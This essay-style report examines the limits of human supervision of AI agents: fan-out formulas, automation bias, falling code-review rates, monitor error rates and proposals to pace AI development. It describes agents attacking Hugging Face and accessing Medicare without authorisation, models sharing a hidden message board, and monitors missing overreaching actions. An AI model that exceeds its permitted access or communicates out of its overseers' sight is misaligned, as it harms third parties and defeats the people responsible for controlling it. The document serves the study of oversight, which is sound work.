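Robotics researchers met this problem when single operators began to direct several robots. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can keep busy. The usual estimate is

N = W/A + 1

where W is how long an agent works before it needs a person and A is how much of the person's time it then takes. If agents work for 30 minutes and each result takes 5 minutes to check, the person can deal with six others while the first is working, so N is 7.

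Suppose new agents work twice as fast but each result takes just as long to check. W drops to 15 minutes and N to 4, but the person still checks 12 results an hour, so the faster agents don't add any checked work. As in Amdahl's law, the step that doesn't get faster limits the whole process. Even if agents finished instantly, a single agent would keep the person fully occupied at the same 12 results an hour.

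Seven is an optimistic number because agents don't finish at regular intervals. If working and checking times vary randomly around the same averages (following an exponential distribution), seven agents yield just under 10 checked results an hour instead of 12, and each result waits about eight minutes to be checked. Mary Cummings and her colleagues added waiting time to the formula for this reason when they studied people operating several drones. Some of the waiting happens because the operator hasn't noticed that a drone needs attention. Someone supervising seven agents also has to remember what each one was doing, which is hard with a working memory of about four chunks.

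Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had about 30,000 agents running at once. If each person supervised seven agents, the job would occupy nearly 4,300 people full time. The company also said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it used its own models to rate who had led the work. Claude still had human supervision when it led, but at that scale people can't be spending five minutes checking each result.

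### Why approval becomes a habit

Many agents ask permission before they do anything that might cause harm, such as deleting a file. In March 2026 Anthropic said that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 per cent of these requests. Most requests may be harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless, but someone who approves nearly every request has little reason to read the next one closely.

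Many users stop answering approval requests. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with hundreds of sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. Narayanan and Kapoor would consider this an improvement, but users can intervene only when they notice something wrong.

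Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for themselves. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with help from a computer that announced important events. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students working without it. When the computer recommended the wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

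Expertise reduces this bias but does not remove it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggested rating was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

Watching for rare events is also hard in itself. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed submarines by having people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people searching cluttered images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and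 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Reviewers might therefore miss a larger share of an agent's errors as the agent becomes more reliable. Fewer errors can still get through in total, since 30 per cent of a very small number is less than 7 per cent of a large one, but the reviewer catches a smaller share than their record on frequent errors would suggest.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave the operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that operators need practice to maintain, but the automation has removed that practice. Operators also tend to be needed in unusual situations, where ordinary practice would help least. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which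 rarely need intervention, may need the largest investment in operator training.

Later evidence from aviation partly supports her. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' manual control had held up fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what to do next. Supervising an AI agent depends much more on that kind of thinking than on manual skill.

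Bainbridge also argued that when engineers introduce a computer because it can decide faster and weigh more factors than a person, nobody can check in real time whether it is following its rules. An operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable overall. People who have to approve an AI agent's actions one at a time are therefore expected to do the kind of checking she thought impossible.

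### Code review at twice the volume

Software companies provide the best evidence of what happens to supervision when output rises, because they keep records of both. Programmers usually change a shared program by submitting a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can examine before it goes in. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

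| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The first row, which covers the 564 developers with at least three active months, shows a rise to 2.09 times the level of early 2025. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues estimate that AI use accounted for only part of this rise, multiplying the level by about 1.46.

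The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. If the review shares and the total start from the same months, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The obvious measures of quality did not get worse. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had added little, or the AI reviewers were catching what people used to catch. He and colleagues read the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that their measures miss outages and code that has become harder to maintain. The company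 had chosen to use AI heavily and set no limit on what developers spent on it, so other firms may see smaller gains and less strain on review.

Evidence from open-source projects points the same way. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests got no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people and AI working together also closed most of their pull requests without an explicit review. Changes from people with little responsibility for the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the opposite of what a team would normally want. This evidence is harder to interpret, however, because many open-source projects are small and may have nobody available to review changes.

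*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations that publish AI research code. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the typical rate for pull requests with signs of AI was 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared once the analysis adjusted for how many pull requests each person made, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", who run many agents, the human review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such tools were in use, to below 30 per cent. Their low starting rate suggests that people who already worked with little review were the most likely to adopt fleets of agents.

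When people do review AI-written code, it can take longer than reviewing human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-written code. He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes at their company took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to acceptance. In the formula for N, A may therefore be rising while W falls.

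### How long people took to notice

When nobody reviews an agent's action before it takes effect, control depends on how soon somebody finds out about it. Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026 show how long that can take. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began. OpenAI's agents had also accessed Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for older people, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later.

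Another delay was longer. According to thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI spent months training models that shared what amounted to a message board, and discovered this only after the Hugging Face attack.

An agent that acts once every ten seconds can take nearly 78,000 actions in nine days. By the rule for delayed feedback, a supervisor who learns of errors nine days late can at best correct trends that last more than a month. Two incidents are too few to tell how long the delay usually is, and the published record is probably unrepresentative, because companies have little reason to announce incidents they stop immediately and cannot announce those they never notice.

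### Alternatives to approving every action

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend auditing AI systems before and during use, monitoring them for unusual behaviour, giving them only the privileges their task needs, and making their actions reversible. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that controlling AI without first solving alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

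Auditors find common faults much more easily than rare ones. If an agent does something unacceptable in one of every thousand tasks, an auditor has to examine about 3,000 randomly chosen tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. At five minutes each, that takes 250 hours. The effort may be worthwhile for a system that stays the same for years, but a company that replaces its model every few months has to repeat the audit each time.

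Monitoring is closer to what Bainbridge thought people could do, but somebody has to decide which alarms matter. In March 2026, Anthropic published test results for an automatic monitor that replaces most of Claude Code's permission requests. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. That means few false alarms for one user, but 30,000 agents each acting once a minute would set off 7,200 an hour. If each took a minute to dismiss, the work would occupy 120 people full time. Claude Code avoids this by having the agent try another approach when the monitor blocks it, so most alarms never reach a person.

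Least privilege suits fast agents best, because it takes effect before they act and doesn't need anyone to watch them. But people want agents for open-ended tasks because they don't know in advance what those tasks will need, and least privilege requires them to predict it. An agent with no internet access can't send company data to a stranger, but it also can't look up the manual for the software it is repairing. If the agent has to ask for access each time, the 93 per cent approval rate suggests that people will usually grant it.

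Making actions reversible gives people longer to notice a mistake. Programmers can restore an earlier version of a program in minutes, and a bank can hold a large payment overnight. Some actions, such as publishing private data, cannot be undone, and others become permanent after a while. A company that deletes its backups after 30 days cannot restore a lost file if it discovers the loss six weeks later.

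AI can also help the reviewers. Suppose a second system checks every result and passes one in 20 to a person. The person's average time per result falls from 5 minutes to 15 seconds, and by the same formula they can supervise 121 agents instead of 7. But they see only what the second system selects, so their control depends on how well it selects. If both systems come from the same company and were trained on similar data, they may miss the same mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest having simpler and more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones, which could reduce that risk, though a simple system may be unable to assess sophisticated work.

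These methods work better together. A company could let agents work freely on copies of its data, have other systems check the results, and reserve human approval for the few irreversible steps. It would then need to identify those steps correctly and keep its agents working only on the copies.

The Hugging Face attack is a problem for the claim that this isn't especially hard. OpenAI has unusual expertise and strong reasons to avoid such an incident, yet it took nine days to identify its own agents. The attack also happened during an evaluation, before the agents reached customers, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks to come mainly from deployment. They could reply that an agent able to reach outside computers is already in use, even if its developer calls the exercise an evaluation, and that established security methods would have prevented the attack. This is reasonable, but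 it means that developers have to apply the same controls during development as in deployment, and apply them to each new system before they know what it can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to help, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. That should work for errors that customers notice quickly. At the company He and colleagues studied, however, the target measured the number of finished changes, not who had checked them.

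### Slowing the machines

Companies could also slow AI development until supervision catches up. Scientific American reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing development, loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* urged people to prepare for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

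Dario Amodei took up the letter's phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the Hugging Face attack suggested what more capable agents might do. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He argues that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the danger.

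Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk said Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*.

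OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their own work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. According to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the company wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its models, and no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continues, and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety-related work.

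Amodei (2026) made the announcement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also proposes five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to build its own successors, and pacing in general. On the limits on building successors, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research that makes later models more capable, and that it wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

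The 2026 incidents are a rough test of these waiting periods, if the purpose of waiting is to let people discover what a new model does. Fourteen days would have been long enough to trace the Hugging Face attack but not to learn of the Medicare access. Learning of the access took 44 to 74 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out, so even a 60-day wait might have been too short.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also suggested flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed people. Someone would have to measure that distance, and there may be no single scale for it. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has also proposed a narrower measure, perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens, and lower values are better. Perplexity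 is easy to compute, but it measures little of what a model gains from later training as an agent.

### Objections to a slowdown

Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the new one. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing, made before selling shares to the public. A false statement in that filing would carry legal penalties, so the delay was probably real, but the filing presented it as a business risk, while the essay presented it as leadership on safety. Embedded evaluators could settle such doubts if they were free to publish what they found.

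Critics also question the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself, especially at the suggestion of the company that was winning. Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI firm, told PYMNTS (*Experts Say Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*) that most business customers don't use the newest models, so developers could save billions on training and sell what they have. New rules might also burden their cheaper rivals. These are good reasons to want someone other than the companies to set and enforce the pace, but they don't show that a slower pace would be a mistake, since a policy that profits the companies can still be sensible.

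A more practical objection is that developers who slow down will fall behind those who don't. Amodei partly accepts this. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he describes American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, counters that Anthropic encourages everyone to race by staying in front, and that its safety standards are inadequate even if rivals copy them.

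Others doubt that a slowdown is needed. The business lecturer Chris Selland told PYMNTS that talk of AI improving itself involved a lot of exaggeration, and that developers would move only as fast as customers could absorb new models. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would do more harm than good if AI is a normal technology. Their objection applies less to Amodei's first step, because embedded evaluators are a form of auditing, which they recommend.

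Pacing also addresses only part of the supervision problem. Slower development would give people longer to study each model and correct their controls before the next one arrives, which is one of the conditions P4 depends on. It would not reduce the number of agents already at work or give reviewers more time for each result. A company could do both by limiting how many agents run at once. With 100 reviewers and the working times used earlier, it could run at most 700 agents if people checked everything. It would lose much of the output it bought the agents for, and a competitor that checked less would look more productive, at least until something went wrong.
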